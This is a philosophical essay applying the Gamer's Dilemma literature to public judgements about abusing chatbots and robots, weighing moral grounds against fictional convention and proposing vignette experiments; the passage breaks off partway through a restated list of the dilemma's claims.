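# Moral grounds and fictional convention in public judgements about mistreating AI systems

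## Mistreated machines and the Gamer's Dilemma

A player of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* steers a car onto the pavement, kills a pedestrian and drives on. Another man spends an hour threatening and degrading a chatbot, and continues after its replies turn into pleas for him to stop. Someone who is untroubled by the first scene may well object to the second. Philosophers and psychologists study what such reactions rest on. One possibility is moral grounding, which means that the judgement rests on a reason such as harm, disrespect or bad character. Another is fictional convention, a shared expectation about what games and stories normally show and how audiences respond. Players have been shooting at figures on screens since the arcade games of the 1970s, but hardly anyone has comparable experience with a chatbot that produces pleas like these.

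Survey answers leave out most of this. Suppose a respondent marks the first scene "not wrong" and the second "wrong". For the game, "not wrong" might mean that the killing hurt nobody, that moral judgements don't apply inside a game, or that this is what people do in *Grand Theft Auto*. A respondent who marks the game scene "wrong" might object to the player's enjoyment, or might just find the scene nasty. A respondent who marks the chatbot scene "wrong" may think that the program suffers. She may also think that it doesn't, but that a man who can do this for an hour is cruel or is practising to be. Or the scene may be new to her and make her uncomfortable, and she chooses "wrong" because it is the closest answer available.

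The question reached a wider public in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its chatbot Claude would end abusive conversations. In *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, Boyd (2025) takes both this announcement and Elon Musk's remark that "torturing AI is not okay" to imply that a chatbot can, or at least might, suffer harm. People also use chatbots to act out stories, the subject of *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), so a conversation that looks abusive may be fiction.

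### The dilemma in three claims

The best-developed tools for sorting these answers come from a debate about video games. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, began by observing that most people think murder is wrong, but that virtual murder "scarcely raises an eyebrow". Virtual murder means directing one's character to do something that would count as murder if the game world were real. Nobody dies in a computer game, and some would say that a virtual murder is no worse than taking a pawn in chess. Ali (2015), in *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, illustrates the definition with two games. In *Uncharted*, the hero mostly kills people who are trying to kill him, so the player's acts are virtual self-defence. In *Dishonored*, the hero is an assassin who could sneak past his victims, so the player commits virtual murder when he kills them instead. The victims in these cases are characters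 that the computer controls, because attacking another player's character would involve a second real person.

Luck then pointed out that the same excuse covers virtual sexual abuse, which also has no real victim but which most people do not excuse. The victim in his example was a child. Montefiore and Formosa (2022), in *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, think the underlying reaction is broader. They note that popular games such as *Bioshock* and *Crusader Kings 2* include the killing of children, while games that include the sexual assault of adults are scarce and have been widely banned. If they are right, sexual violence provokes the reaction whatever the victim's age. Coghlan (2025), in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*, accordingly refers more generally to acts of violation. An adult victim also makes the comparison cleaner, because the two acts then differ in one fewer respect.

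With that version in place, the Gamer's Dilemma consists of three claims, each plausible when taken alone:

1. Virtual murder is morally permissible.
2. Virtual sexual abuse is morally impermissible.
3. Nobody can show a morally relevant difference between the two.

If the third claim means that no such difference exists, the three claims are jointly inconsistent, because acts alike in every morally relevant respect must get the same verdict. A weaker reading, closer to Montefiore and Formosa's wording, is that a difference may exist but someone who holds the first two claims cannot identify it. On this reading she isn't contradicting herself, but she needs a reason for judging the acts differently and does not have one.

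As Ali reconstructs the argument, people consider virtual murder permissible because it directly harms no one, since game characters are not moral patients, that is, beings that can themselves be wronged. But the characters in a game of sexual abuse aren't moral patients either, so the same reasoning would permit that game too. Ali allows that either act might cause indirect harm, for instance to the player's habits or to society, but he sees no reason to suppose that only one of them does, at least until someone has evidence. A gamer who wants to be consistent must then give up a large share of the most popular games or accept games that most people find repugnant.

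The usual defence, "It's only a game", rests on a position that Montefiore and Formosa call amoralism. Amoralists hold that acts inside a game harm nobody and therefore lie outside moral assessment. Some of them describe play as a "magic circle" where ordinary morality does not apply. On this view, the driver in *Grand Theft Auto V* has only moved some pixels. Moralists reply that what a player does in a game is open to moral assessment, most often because of how it affects the player and, through the player, other people.

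Amoralists, who place virtual acts outside moral assessment, can easily explain why virtual murder is permissible, but they must then either accept virtual sexual abuse as well or explain how something outside moral assessment can be wrong. Moralists can condemn virtual sexual abuse but must explain why their grounds for doing so do not also condemn virtual murder. In *The Gamer's Dilemma*, an IAI essay for general readers, Garry Young reports meeting both attitudes among his students. Many are visibly disgusted by the idea of games that enact sexual violence but unmoved by the idea of playing a brutal serial killer. Others ask what the difference is supposed to be, since it's just a game, and a few dislike all such games. These are a teacher's impressions, without counts, but they suggest that many people are amoralists about virtual killing but not about virtual sexual violence.

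Philosophers have answered the dilemma in three ways, which include resolving it and dissolving it. Those who resolve it reject the third claim by finding the missing moral difference, for example that sexual violence in a game eroticises the inequality of a real group. The dilemma can also be dissolved by denying one of the first two claims. Ali takes this approach, arguing that neither verdict holds across all kinds of game, and philosophers have since produced a separate literature on how far this narrows the dilemma.

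Montefiore and Formosa propose a third course, which is to resist the dilemma. They accept that in some cases players find virtual murder permissible and virtual sexual abuse impermissible, but they doubt that the difference has a moral basis. Taste, narrative habit or aesthetic convention may explain it instead. They allow that a player who says "wrong" may well mean morally wrong, but they question what that reaction is based on. Adding the word "morally" to a survey question will therefore not separate moral grounds from conventional ones, because a person can sincerely report a moral verdict that convention has produced.

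### Where a chatbot differs from a game character

Luck, Montefiore and Bartel (2025) extend the comparison to machines in *The Robo-Barbie Dilemma*. They use the term "artificial moral patients" for things that people have successfully made to resemble moral patients but that are not moral patients. Their examples include ChatGPT, social robots, sex dolls and game characters, and they consider whether work on the Gamer's Dilemma offers a useful framework for deciding how to treat them. The idea has considerable merit, since designers have given both the pedestrian and the chatbot some of the outward signs of a being that can suffer, and users can excuse mistreating a chatbot with "it's only a program" just as they can excuse mistreating a game character with "it's only a game".

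The two cases differ in a fairly basic way, however. The pedestrian exists only in the fiction. Outside it, there are only graphics and the code that moved them, and nobody was run over. A chatbot conversation may contain no fiction at all. The man in the opening example typed real messages to a real system, which processed them and generated replies. Even if he had framed the exchange as a story, the system would still exist after the story ended.

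This affects the central premise of the dilemma. Hardly anyone disputes that the pedestrian feels nothing, but people disagree about chatbots. Boyd finds no good reason to believe that any chatbot is conscious or can suffer, but he reads the statements by Anthropic and Musk as leaving at least a chance of it. The term "artificial moral patient" settles the matter by definition. This is legitimate in a philosophical argument but impossible in a survey, because respondents have their own beliefs about machines and a definition won't change them. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the chatbot suffers has an ordinary moral reason to object to tormenting it. She faces no dilemma between the chatbot and the pedestrian, because she can name the relevant difference.

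Abusing a chatbot can also affect people outside any fiction. Boyd describes customers who provoked the chatbots that took some drive-through orders for the fast-food chain Taco Bell. One customer ordered 18,000 waters and temporarily crashed the system. A respondent who calls that wrong may be thinking of the staff and the customers waiting behind, and have no view about the chatbot. Another respondent may side with the customer, whose order, Boyd suggests, might express justified anger at an unwelcome machine.

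Role-play makes things harder still. A user can ask a chatbot to play a prisoner in a horror story and then threaten the prisoner. The threats are part of the story, as killing is part of the game, but another user may type exactly the same words in earnest. Ali's account of games helps here because it distinguishes the in-game context, which fixes what the character does in its world, from the gamer's context, which covers what the player knows and intends. In his example, a player who fantasises about murder notices that he looks like the hero of *Uncharted*, mutes the sound, skips the story and kills to act out the fantasy. The hero still acts in self-defence, but Ali argues that the player commits virtual murder *by way of* that self-defence.

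The same thing can happen in a chat window. One user threatens the fictional prisoner because the plot calls for it. Another uses the plot as a pretext, because he enjoys extracting pleas from a machine he believes is frightened. Their transcripts might be identical, but the first user performs only a fictional act, while the second also performs a real one. A third user, who abuses the chatbot over a botched order, performs only a real act. "Abusing a chatbot" can therefore mean several different acts, and respondents may each imagine a different setting if a survey question doesn't specify one.

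Some cases combine features of video games and chatbots. *Communicative Artificial Intelligence for Nonplayer Characters in Digital Games* (Ford, 2025) maps the use of generative AI for game characters. When a language model writes a shopkeeper's lines, a player who kills the shopkeeper is doing what players have long done in a recognisable game setting, but the shopkeeper's pleas come from the same sort of system as a chatbot's. This killing should trouble people about as little as any other in the game if convention governs their judgements, but more if they care whether the system producing the words might have a mind.

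All three responses also apply to the opening pair of cases. A resolver says that the man at the keyboard does something morally worse than the player, perhaps because he risks causing suffering or because he is cruel without a plot to excuse it. A dissolver says that one of the two reactions is mistaken, because either the chatbot deserves no more concern than the pedestrian or the game is less innocent than it seemed. Someone who resists would say that the unease about the chatbot is real but has little to do with morality, since such scenes don't yet belong to a familiar genre that people know how to interpret.

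### What a vignette experiment can show

Researchers often use vignette experiments to test which of these accounts fits what people think. They write a short scenario, or vignette, in two or more versions that differ in a chosen detail. Each participant reads one version, assigned at random, and everyone answers the same questions. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) shows how small the difference can be. Participants read about the workplace tasks of either "a personal assistant" or "an AI-based chatbot assistant", with a definition added to make clear which it was. They then rated, among other things, how far the assistant deserved moral consideration, on a scale from 1 to 7, with items adapted from statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".

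To apply the method to the man and his chatbot, researchers might have two hundred people read that he torments the chatbot in ordinary use. Another two hundred would read the same exchange with an added sentence saying that he and the chatbot are acting out a horror story. Only the frame, meaning what the text tells respondents about the setting, would differ. Because respondents are assigned at random, the two groups should be much alike in age, experience with games and opinions about machines. Suppose the average acceptability rating is 2.5 in the first group and 4.5 in the second (the figures are invented). A difference that large between groups of that size would be hard to attribute to chance, and the researchers could attribute it to the added sentence.

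They would not yet know why the sentence worked. People may have concluded from it that the man means no harm, which is a moral consideration, or they may have recognised this as horror, where they expect torment. Both explanations predict the same two points of difference, so an experiment that varies only the frame cannot distinguish between them.

It is also easy in this debate to confuse describing what people judge with showing that they judge rightly. Hemmingsen (2024), in *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma*, distinguishes three purposes for studying the dilemma. One may ask what causes people to react as they do, which is a question for psychology and the social sciences. One may use the dilemma as a test case for moral or metaphysical theories, in which case it hardly matters whether the winning theory matches how anyone actually thinks. Or one may want guidance on how to act, which Hemmingsen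 argues requires a distinction that both justifies people's reactions and reflects their actual moral commitments. Whether a proposed distinction reflects those commitments is an empirical question, so he calls for experiments.

Experiments can even cast doubt on the dilemma's starting point. Hemmingsen cites a survey by Formosa and colleagues whose respondents rated both virtual murder and virtual sexual abuse unacceptable, with sexual abuse rated worse. The dilemma's first claim is therefore false as a description of those respondents. A weaker, comparative puzzle remains about the act gap, the difference in rated acceptability between two acts. A rating scale can measure this gap whether or not anyone finds either act permissible.

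The causes of a moral judgement bear only indirectly on whether it is justified. Suppose experienced players accept virtual murder merely because they have seen so much of it. A dissolver who already had an argument against virtual murder could then explain why so many people fail to notice the wrong, but this explanation would not itself show that virtual murder is wrong. People can pick up a correct opinion through habit, and someone whose unease about the tormented chatbot began as unfamiliarity may still turn out to have good reasons for it.

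## The view that the judgements have moral grounds

Anyone who defends the ordinary verdicts on moral grounds needs a reason to condemn virtual sexual violence that largely does not apply to virtual murder. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons, and most have a counterpart for chatbots and robots. Each also implies a prediction that a survey can test. If respondents condemn an act because of a certain feature, removing that feature from the scenario should soften their verdict, while changing other details should have little effect. Respondents only need to believe that the act has the feature, since a person can sincerely condemn a game for a harm it never causes.

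### Harm outside the game

The most familiar argument is about how players behave after the game. It is wrong to amuse oneself in ways that make one more likely to hurt people. Playing at sexual violence does this, while playing at murder does not, or does so much less. Therefore, only playing at sexual violence is wrong.

Montefiore and Formosa point out that this argument needs evidence both that games affect players and that the two kinds of game differ in their effects. The first claim has a good deal of support. They cite a 2015 review by the American Psychological Association that reported a consistent relation between violent games and aggression, although the effect is not large and other influences may outweigh it. They found hardly any evidence for the second claim, because few researchers have studied the consequences of virtual sexual violence. A defender can reply that the effects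 may still differ, and Montefiore and Formosa leave the argument open for that reason, but it does not justify confidence at present.

However, the argument is easy to test as an account of what people think. Researchers could tell half the respondents that long-term studies found no effect of either game on how players treat others. If people base their judgements on expected harm, the act gap should shrink in that half, at least among those who believe the statement. Respondents who expect both games to do equal damage should show little gap to begin with. The player's enjoyment should matter only to people who take it as a sign of what he will do next.

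### What the depiction is and what it means

Christopher Bartel argued in 2012 that the difference between virtual murder and virtual child sexual abuse lies in the images themselves. He was addressing the original version of the dilemma, where the victim is a child. On his account, child pornography is wrong, and a game that depicts the sexual abuse of a child contains actual child pornography even though the child is virtual, so playing the game is wrong. The argument does not apply to virtual murder, because images of murder are not a category of images that is wrong in itself.

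One objection, which Montefiore and Formosa credit to Garry Young, is that this material is wrong because producing it harms real children, whereas a game harms none. Defenders can answer that the imagery may also do cultural harm, and that it invites real erotic pleasure whoever or whatever it depicts. Morgan Luck and Nathan Ellerby published further objections in 2013, and *Between death and suffering* (Coghlan and Cox, 2023) reports that Bartel later conceded the argument. Even if it succeeded, the argument would not cover an example devised by Ali, in which the abuse takes place off screen and no image of it exists. Coghlan and Cox maintain that players would still experience that scene quite differently from a killing. The argument also doesn't apply directly to an adult victim. Many people see nothing wrong with pornography as such, so its defender would have to explain what is wrong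 with this kind.

If Bartel were right about why people object, cutting away before the act would remove most of the objection to virtual sexual abuse and would barely affect ratings of virtual murder. People should also object much less to a text-only version than to one with pictures.

Neil Levy had already offered a premise that fits adult victims. He argues that pornography of this sort harms women's efforts to achieve sexual equality by making inequality erotic. Stephanie Patridge argues more broadly that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning" because they are tied to harmful norms about a real group, such as women or a racial minority. A player cannot cancel that meaning by insisting that he intends nothing by it. Sexual violence in a game tends to carry such a meaning, but ordinary virtual murder does not, because no comparable norm favours murder.

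Patridge saw a difficulty in using Levy's argument to resolve the dilemma. People who recoil from a game about abusing a child are surely thinking of the child, so a justification that appeals to women's equality would fit their reaction only by accident. The mismatch largely disappears in Montefiore and Formosa's broader version of the dilemma, with an adult woman as the victim. They report that Australian authorities counted 396 victims of homicide and 27,505 victims of sexual assault in 2020, and that 84 per cent of the sexual assault victims were female. They also cite a survey in which 42 per cent of Australians agreed that women commonly use accusations of sexual assault to get back at men. Montefiore and Formosa know of no similarly troubling attitudes towards murder, so a game about sexual assault has more harmful attitudes to reinforce. Here too, nobody has measured whether such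 games do reinforce them.

On this account, the group the victim belongs to should matter a great deal. A game about murdering members of a persecuted minority should lose much of the tolerance that virtual murder usually enjoys, which should narrow the act gap. Levy's version also implies that people will rate an assault presented as erotic worse than one presented as horrifying. Changing the backstory, for example by setting the game in a kingdom where men and women have always been equal, should make very little difference, because the players don't live in such a society.

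### Gravity, repugnance and motive

Luck (2022), in *The Grave Resolution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, treats the dilemma as one of a family of puzzles. His critics describe the family as covering fictional wrongdoing in general, meaning acts that would be wrong in reality and that people watch, read about or perform within a fiction. People enjoy *Midsomer Murders*, a British television series about killings in picturesque villages, and hold murder mystery parties, but hardly anyone would accept the same entertainment with sexual abuse in place of murder. Luck explains this difference by arguing that some wrongs are too grave to treat lightly, even in fiction. He counts sexual violence among them, but usually not murder, so a light-hearted game about murder can be permissible when one about sexual violence is not.

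Luck uses "graveness" to mean "something like seriousness or solemnity". It depends partly on the act and partly on its setting. A wrong is graver when it is an instance of oppression, by which he means a long-term and systematic denial of justice, as rape typically is and murder typically isn't. A wrong is also graver when it happened very recently or when the fiction comes very close to reality.

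Montefiore and Formosa (2023), in *Crossing the Fictional Line*, doubt that the wrongs people object to in games are graver than the ones they accept, as Luck's theory requires. Criminal law generally punishes murder at least as severely as sexual violence. Many players accept sadistic killing and hacking off limbs in a game, but would probably object to one in which they repeatedly mock a disabled child, although the mockery is far less grave. Montefiore and Formosa also note that people may condemn a game about sexual abuse even when it treats the subject with complete seriousness. Luck has an answer to the first two points. Courts do not set sentences by the history of injustice behind an offence, so punishment is a poor guide to graveness in his sense, and the disabled child belongs to a group with such a history. But the more Luck's theory relies on oppression, the closer it comes to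 Patridge's, and without an independent test of graveness, "grave" could end up meaning no more than "unsuitable for jokes".

Luck's view predicts an interaction effect, which is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of another. Suppose, using invented figures, people rate acceptability from 1 to 7. In a comic game they give murder a 5 and sexual assault a 2. In a sombre game they still give murder a 5 but give sexual assault a 4. The gap between the two acts falls from 3 points to 1, so the interaction effect is 2 points. If the gap were the same in both games, lightness of treatment would explain none of the gap.

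Coghlan and Cox begin with what a player ought to feel. Some moral emotions depend on the facts. A driver who thinks he has run someone over should feel remorse, but remorse no longer fits once he discovers that he hit a roll of carpet. Remorse does not fit the killing of a game character for the same reason. Disgust is less sensitive to the facts. A fictional scene of an experiment on a living dog can properly disgust viewers who know it is invented. If a viewer controlled the experimenter, it would be fitting for her to feel repugnance at herself, and the same applies to a player, who controls her character.

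They build the following argument on this contrast:

1. Other things being equal, playing a game is wrong if profound repugnance at oneself is a fitting response to playing it.
2. This response fits the player who has her character violate someone, because she can vividly imagine the victim's suffering and its long aftermath.
3. It need not fit the player who has her character commit murder, because the dead experience nothing and there is no continuing suffering to imagine.
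4. So playing at violation is generally wrong, and playing at murder need not be.

Their example comes from a mission in *Grand Theft Auto V* and has no sexual content. As one character, the player tortures a man who is strapped to a chair and begging for mercy, and must revive him when his heart stops. As another, the player uses the vague description obtained by the torture to pick out and shoot a guest at a party, who may well be the wrong man. Although the game presents the two acts in a comparable style, the torture drew heavy criticism from players and reviewers and the shooting did not. Coghlan (2025) has since extended the idea to the threat such play can pose to a player's moral identity.

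Torture is also the main counterexample. Montefiore and Formosa include it among the acts that players routinely accept, and if they are right, people do not respond to violation as such. Coghlan and Cox can reply that a feeling may be fitting even if hardly anyone has it, so indifferent players do not refute them. This reply protects their moral claim but does not explain what the public thinks. A better reply would be that games often show injury without lingering on anyone's distress. Montefiore and Luck examine the proposal at length in *The repugnant resolution*.

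A survey can vary this. If the argument is right, respondents should rate torture with no sexual element about as badly as sexual assault, and a killing that follows long pleading much worse than a quick one. Reminding them that the victim is fictional should change little. Coghlan and Cox do not discuss chatbots, but the argument has implications for them too. Making a chatbot plead over many days should repel even people who are certain that it feels nothing. Deleting it should repel them less, if they think of deletion as a kind of death.

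*Splintering the gamer's dilemma* (Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, 2020) explains people's different reactions to virtual murder and virtual sexual abuse by what they infer about the player's motives. Most people find a game of sexual abuse aversive, so they expect that anyone who seeks one out has an abnormal and immoral desire, which is a proper object of moral criticism. Choosing a game with murder in it reveals much less, because people have many other reasons to play one. Young distinguishes idle fantasies, which a person can enjoy without wanting to do the thing in reality, from surrogate fantasies, which stand in for something the person does want to do. On Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's account, people take virtual murder to be an idle fantasy and suspect that virtual sexual abuse is a surrogate one.

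The suspicion can be unfair, since a player may reach a scene only because the plot leads there. A deeper worry is that the inference assumes an aversion to such games without explaining it. If people recoil from them merely because they are rare in fiction, then the suspicion rests partly on fictional convention. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen could grant this and keep the moral conclusion, because a convention can make an act reveal something morally bad. Sober dress at funerals is only a custom, but someone who wears a party hat to one may still be showing contempt for the dead.

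The obvious experiment is to tell respondents the player's motive. One player reviews games for a living and has to finish the scene, while another plays because he would like to do the same thing in reality. If inferred desire explains the act gap, the gap should almost close, because respondents should excuse the reviewer for either act and condemn the other player for either. Coghlan and Cox would expect a good part of the gap to remain, since a player who is tormenting a character can always switch the game off.

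### The corresponding grounds for machines

The simplest argument about chatbots is that tormenting one might seriously harm a moral patient, and that it is wrong to risk such harm for a trivial pleasure. Fritts (2022), in *Virtually Inhumane*, gives a Kantian version. Kant held that people owe duties to rational beings. Fritts thinks present chatbots are very probably not rational beings, but adds that nobody can say exactly how some advanced systems reach their outputs, so a Kantian might refrain from cruelty as a precaution.

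Our failure to understand a process is weak evidence that it involves a mind. Nobody fully understands the weather, for example, but that is little reason to think it has a mind. The argument from caution doesn't need this step, because even a small chance of serious harm is reason enough to stop when the user loses almost nothing by stopping. If people object for this reason, their judgements should vary with mind attribution, the extent to which they credit something with feeling, thought or intention. Telling them that the system almost certainly cannot suffer should remove most of the objection. Whether anyone else sees the conversation should make no difference, and neither should calling it a horror story, since a system that can suffer might suffer whether or not the user is pretending.

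Other arguments would hold even if the machine were proved to feel nothing. Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot is a real vice, because it expresses something bad in the person, but that kindness to a robot is not a real virtue. He explains the difference through practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. A virtuous act, unlike a vicious one, requires a being that can feel and that deserves moral consideration, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot is not such a being. Petting a robot dog is therefore not admirable, but kicking one may show that a person is cruel.

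Mark Coeckelbergh replied that virtue and vice should be treated alike. He argued that vice also takes practical wisdom, since a person who sets out to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. Sparrow could answer that knowing how to damage something is only a skill, and that practical wisdom includes caring about the right things. If so, the asymmetry between virtue and vice holds, but only for those who accept this rather demanding idea of wisdom.

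If ordinary people share Sparrow's view, they will condemn cruelty to a robot more strongly than they praise an equal kindness, whereas if they share Coeckelbergh's, their blame and praise will be equally strong. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested this with 146 adults in the United States in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each participant read four scenarios, all set at the same one of ten levels, from very bad to very good treatment of robots. They rated how virtuous the person in each scenario was and then how permissible the action was. A symmetrical curve best described the relation between the two ratings, and Wang and colleagues concluded that people praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. Their published averages are consistent with this conclusion. Across the four virtues, the mean is about 3.1 at the worst level and 7.9 at the best, each about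 2.4 points from the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

This is weak evidence against Sparrow's claim as a description of public opinion. The three questions about permissibility hardly measured the same thing. Their Cronbach's alpha, an index of how well answers to related questions agree, was 0.288, and researchers commonly look for 0.7 or more. Permissibility is also a poor measure for comparing kindness with cruelty, because rescuing a robot may be better than ignoring it without being more permissible. Even a clear asymmetry would have been hard to interpret, because people generally react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. Sparrow's explanation therefore requires a larger asymmetry for robots than for humans, and testing that would take matching scenarios in which the person is cruel or kind to another human.

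Even without an asymmetry, people might object to cruelty because of what it shows about the user. If so, their judgements should depend heavily on the user's beliefs and reasons. They should judge a man who thinks the chatbot is frightened and carries on for fun far more harshly than an engineer who types the same threats to test a safety filter. They should blame a user for even a single evening of cruelty, and it should not matter much to them whether the machine can suffer.

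The worry that cruelty carries over to people is different, because it concerns what the user will do later. Kant applied it to animals in his lectures on ethics. He thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that a man who is cruel to them becomes hard in his dealings with other people. By the same reasoning, cruelty to lifelike machines is wrong because it wears down the feelings that restrain cruelty to people, and it is wrong to wear those feelings down. Fritts reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues and vices by practice. Her example is Replika, an app that offers artificial companions. Some male users paid for a "romantic partner" and then abused it, and critics feared that they were forming habits they would carry into relationships with real partners.

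The standard objection is that abusing a program may be cathartic, so that a man who vents his anger on it spares his family. Fritts answers that the app may also tempt people with no inclination to cruelty to try out demeaning behaviour, because they believe they can't hurt anyone. Both effects could occur in different users, and only evidence about actual behaviour would show which is larger. The argument also faces the same problem as the harm-based response to the Gamer's Dilemma. If practising cruelty on a lifelike figure hardens people, practising murder on increasingly lifelike game characters might do so too.

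People who reason in Kant's way should think it worse to smash a lifelike robot, with a face and a voice, than a warehouse robot of the same price, even if they believe neither has feelings. They should also think years of abuse worse than a single evening of it. Evidence that users become gentler with other people after such abuse should weaken their objection, but not the objection of someone who condemns the cruelty for what it already shows about the user.

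Patridge's argument about social meaning can be extended to machines. Fritts reports that the Replika users posted screenshots of their abuse on Reddit, where others joined in mocking the chatbots' replies. If such a chatbot has a woman's name, voice and manner, the posts turn the abuse of something that resembles a woman into shared entertainment, in a society where the abuse of women is common. On Patridge's principle, this is objectionable even if the chatbot feels nothing and the users treat other people well.

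Companies that sell these companions design them to resemble women, and a user who pays for a girlfriend is relying on the resemblance. This answers the objection that a name and a voice do not make a program a representative of women. A stronger objection is that abuse in a private conversation sends no message, because a message needs an audience. If respondents object to the message, they should mind the abuse much less when the chatbot has no gender, or when the user deletes the conversation before anyone else reads it. Respondents who object to the user's cruelty have no reason to think better of him for deleting the conversation.

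## The view that control, realism and context decide

The moral accounts all assume that people object more to virtual sexual violence than to virtual murder because of the acts themselves. But people seldom encounter the two acts in comparable games. They know virtual murder from adventure stories and shooters, while the few well-known games about sexual violence were sold as erotica. People may be responding to this difference in setting, in which case there is no need to find a moral difference between the acts. Ali and Ramirez both try to dissolve the dilemma along these lines.

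### Stories and simulations

In *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, Ali sorts games by the kind of engagement their designers intend. In sporting games, such as *Pong*, players compete. In storytelling games, such as *Uncharted*, they follow a plot. In what he calls simulation games, such as *Microsoft Flight Simulator* and *The Sims*, they are free to do things, with no story to follow and no way to win. A player of the flight simulator may land the plane or crash it. Simulation in this sense doesn't require realism, so even a wholly fantastical game can qualify. Many games mix the types, and *Grand Theft Auto* combines all three.

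Ali argues that the acceptability of an act in a storytelling game depends on the story's moral outlook and on how the game depicts the act. He applies both tests to murder and to sexual violence. His main example is *God of War*, a violent series set in mythical Greece, whose players kill on behalf of its vengeful hero, Kratos, much as readers follow the killings in the *Odyssey*. Ali also imagines a new instalment in which Kratos commits an off-screen sexual assault as a cruel punishment. (The victim is a child, but the reasoning is the same for an adult.) Kratos plainly does wrong, but Ali doubts that the player does, any more than someone who reads a novel about such a man.

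Neither act seems acceptable to him in a simulation game. Without its story, *Grand Theft Auto* would be a city in which the player may rob, abuse and murder people purely for enjoyment. The closest real example he can find is *Manhunt*, which New Zealand, Germany and Australia banned.

This lets Ali explain why the dilemma looked convincing. When people are asked about virtual murder, they think of existing games, nearly all of which are stories or contests. They know hardly any games that feature sexual violence, so they have to invent one. Killing usually serves some further purpose, such as revenge or winning a war, but they can think of no purpose for sexual violence except enjoyment. They therefore invent a game that exists for enjoying the act, and end up comparing murder in a story with sexual violence in a simulator.

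Montefiore and Formosa read this as a theory about control, in which players have much agency in simulation games and little in storytelling games. That reading is natural, but Ali explicitly denies that control matters within a story. He considers scenes that the player only watches, acts that she must perform to continue, and acts that she may choose or avoid. Even if she could choose between an on-screen massacre and an off-screen sexual assault, he does not think the choices would differ in permissibility, because both fit the story. In a simulation, only the player's own wishes give the act a point. The two readings lead to different experiments. If judgements depend on control, respondents should become more lenient when they learn that the game required the act. If Ali is right, adding a choice to the same story should change their judgements little, and removing the story should change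 them a great deal.

A reviewer suggested to Ali that the dilemma might survive if restricted to "similarly positioned" acts within simulation games. He replied that a player who enacts murder for its own sake also acts on a desire to harm an innocent person, so neither act is acceptable, though people may well find the sexual act worse. He thereby defends his claim about permissibility, but he also concedes an act gap within the same type of game, which his theory does not explain.

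### Experiences that feel real

Ramirez (2020), in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma*, focuses more on the player's experience than on the story. He calls an experience "virtually real" if the person treats it as real in the moment. Someone on a simulated plank high above a city may have a racing heart and sweaty palms even as she sincerely says that she is safe in her apartment. Merely feeling present in the virtual place is not enough. Players of shooters, for example, dodge virtual gunfire, but what they do to their opponents rarely traumatises them.

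Two features of a simulation make virtually real experiences more likely. Perspectival fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the user's ordinary way of perceiving. A headset with a first-person view has more of it than a screen with a camera ten feet behind the character, and background music or an ammunition counter reduces it. Context-realism is how closely the simulated world follows the rules the user believes the real one follows. Medieval settings and heroes who survive gunshots reduce it. Characters who respond intelligibly to what happens to them increase it, and Ramirez thinks their behaviour matters much more than lifelike graphics.

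Most killings in *Grand Theft Auto* score low on both features, whereas games about sexual violence are typically designed to cause real arousal and so, he argues, virtually real experience. People judge the acts differently because designers have built the games differently, so their judgements should agree if both acts are given the same design.

As evidence, Ramirez compares two experiments. Mel Slater and colleagues recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants believed they were giving someone painful electric shocks. Slater's participants wore headsets and used physical switches to shock a virtual woman, who squirmed, complained and asked to stop. Ramirez reports that two-thirds went on to give the highest shocks and that participants showed significant distress. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues had people kill virtual characters in versions of the trolley problem,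 for instance by dropping a car on one person or on five. The graphics were better than in Slater's study, but participants used an ordinary screen and the victims stood motionless under the falling car. According to Ramirez, nobody showed comparable distress.

The comparison fits his theory but hardly tests it. Slater's participants repeatedly hurt one pleading person on an experimenter's instructions, while Patil's had to choose which people would die. The second task might trouble people less in any medium. Feeling distress is also different from judging that one has acted wrongly, which is what the dilemma concerns.

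One of Ramirez's main examples is the torture mission in *Grand Theft Auto V*, which Coghlan and Cox explain by the player's fitting repugnance at violating someone. He points out that the camera moves in close, the usual displays vanish, a heart monitor beeps beside the pleading victim, and the player rotates the joystick to imitate the movement of the tool. These are good reasons to expect a stronger reaction than to the game's shootings, but the mission differs from them in both the act and its presentation, so the outcry supports both explanations equally well. A shooting with the same close camera and a pleading victim would help to separate the two explanations.

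Ramirez's theory faces a further difficulty because most people who condemn games about sexual violence have never played one, so a virtually real experience of their own cannot explain their verdict. They may imagine what playing would be like, or infer it from how companies market the games. The theory then becomes one about what people believe players experience. A vignette experiment can test only this version, because its participants read about a headset without wearing one.

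Montefiore and Formosa group Öhman with these philosophers, but he has a broader kind of context in mind. He starts from a puzzle about deepfakes, videos in which software puts a real person's face on another body. Most people allow private sexual fantasies about someone but object to making a pornographic deepfake of her, even if she could never discover it and nobody else could ever see it. Öhman argues that the two cases look alike only when they are treated as a matter between two individuals. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly targets women and, as a practice, degrades them as a group, which ordinary fantasies do not. If the same reasoning applies to games, sexual violence may remain worse even when two games match in every other detail, because the social context still differs. This brings Öhman closer to Patridge's argument about social meaning than to Ali or Ramirez.

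### The same setting for both acts

Luck (2018), in *Has Ali dissolved the gamer's dilemma?*, concluded that Ali had not dissolved it, "at least not fully". According to Montefiore and Formosa, Luck grants that the contrast may disappear when players have very much or very little agency, but maintains that it survives in between, in both stories and simulations. He also points to competitive games such as *Counter-Strike*, which Ali had set aside. A player could invent a story for his police officer in such a game, but Luck answers that he would not be playing it as its designers intended, since they made it for competition.

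Montefiore and Formosa build on this with an imaginary game called *How Low Will You Go?*, which has ten levels and two modes, one for murder and one for sexual violence. The first level resembles a simple illustrated novel, with crude graphics and almost no choices. With each level, both modes become more realistic and give the player more freedom, always by the same amount, until the last level is close to living through the act. They expect players to accept both modes at the first level and reject both at the last. On the middle levels, perhaps four to six, players would still accept murder but reject sexual violence.

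The dilemma that remains is narrower than Luck's original. With an adult victim, it runs:

1. In some cases, virtual murder is morally permissible.
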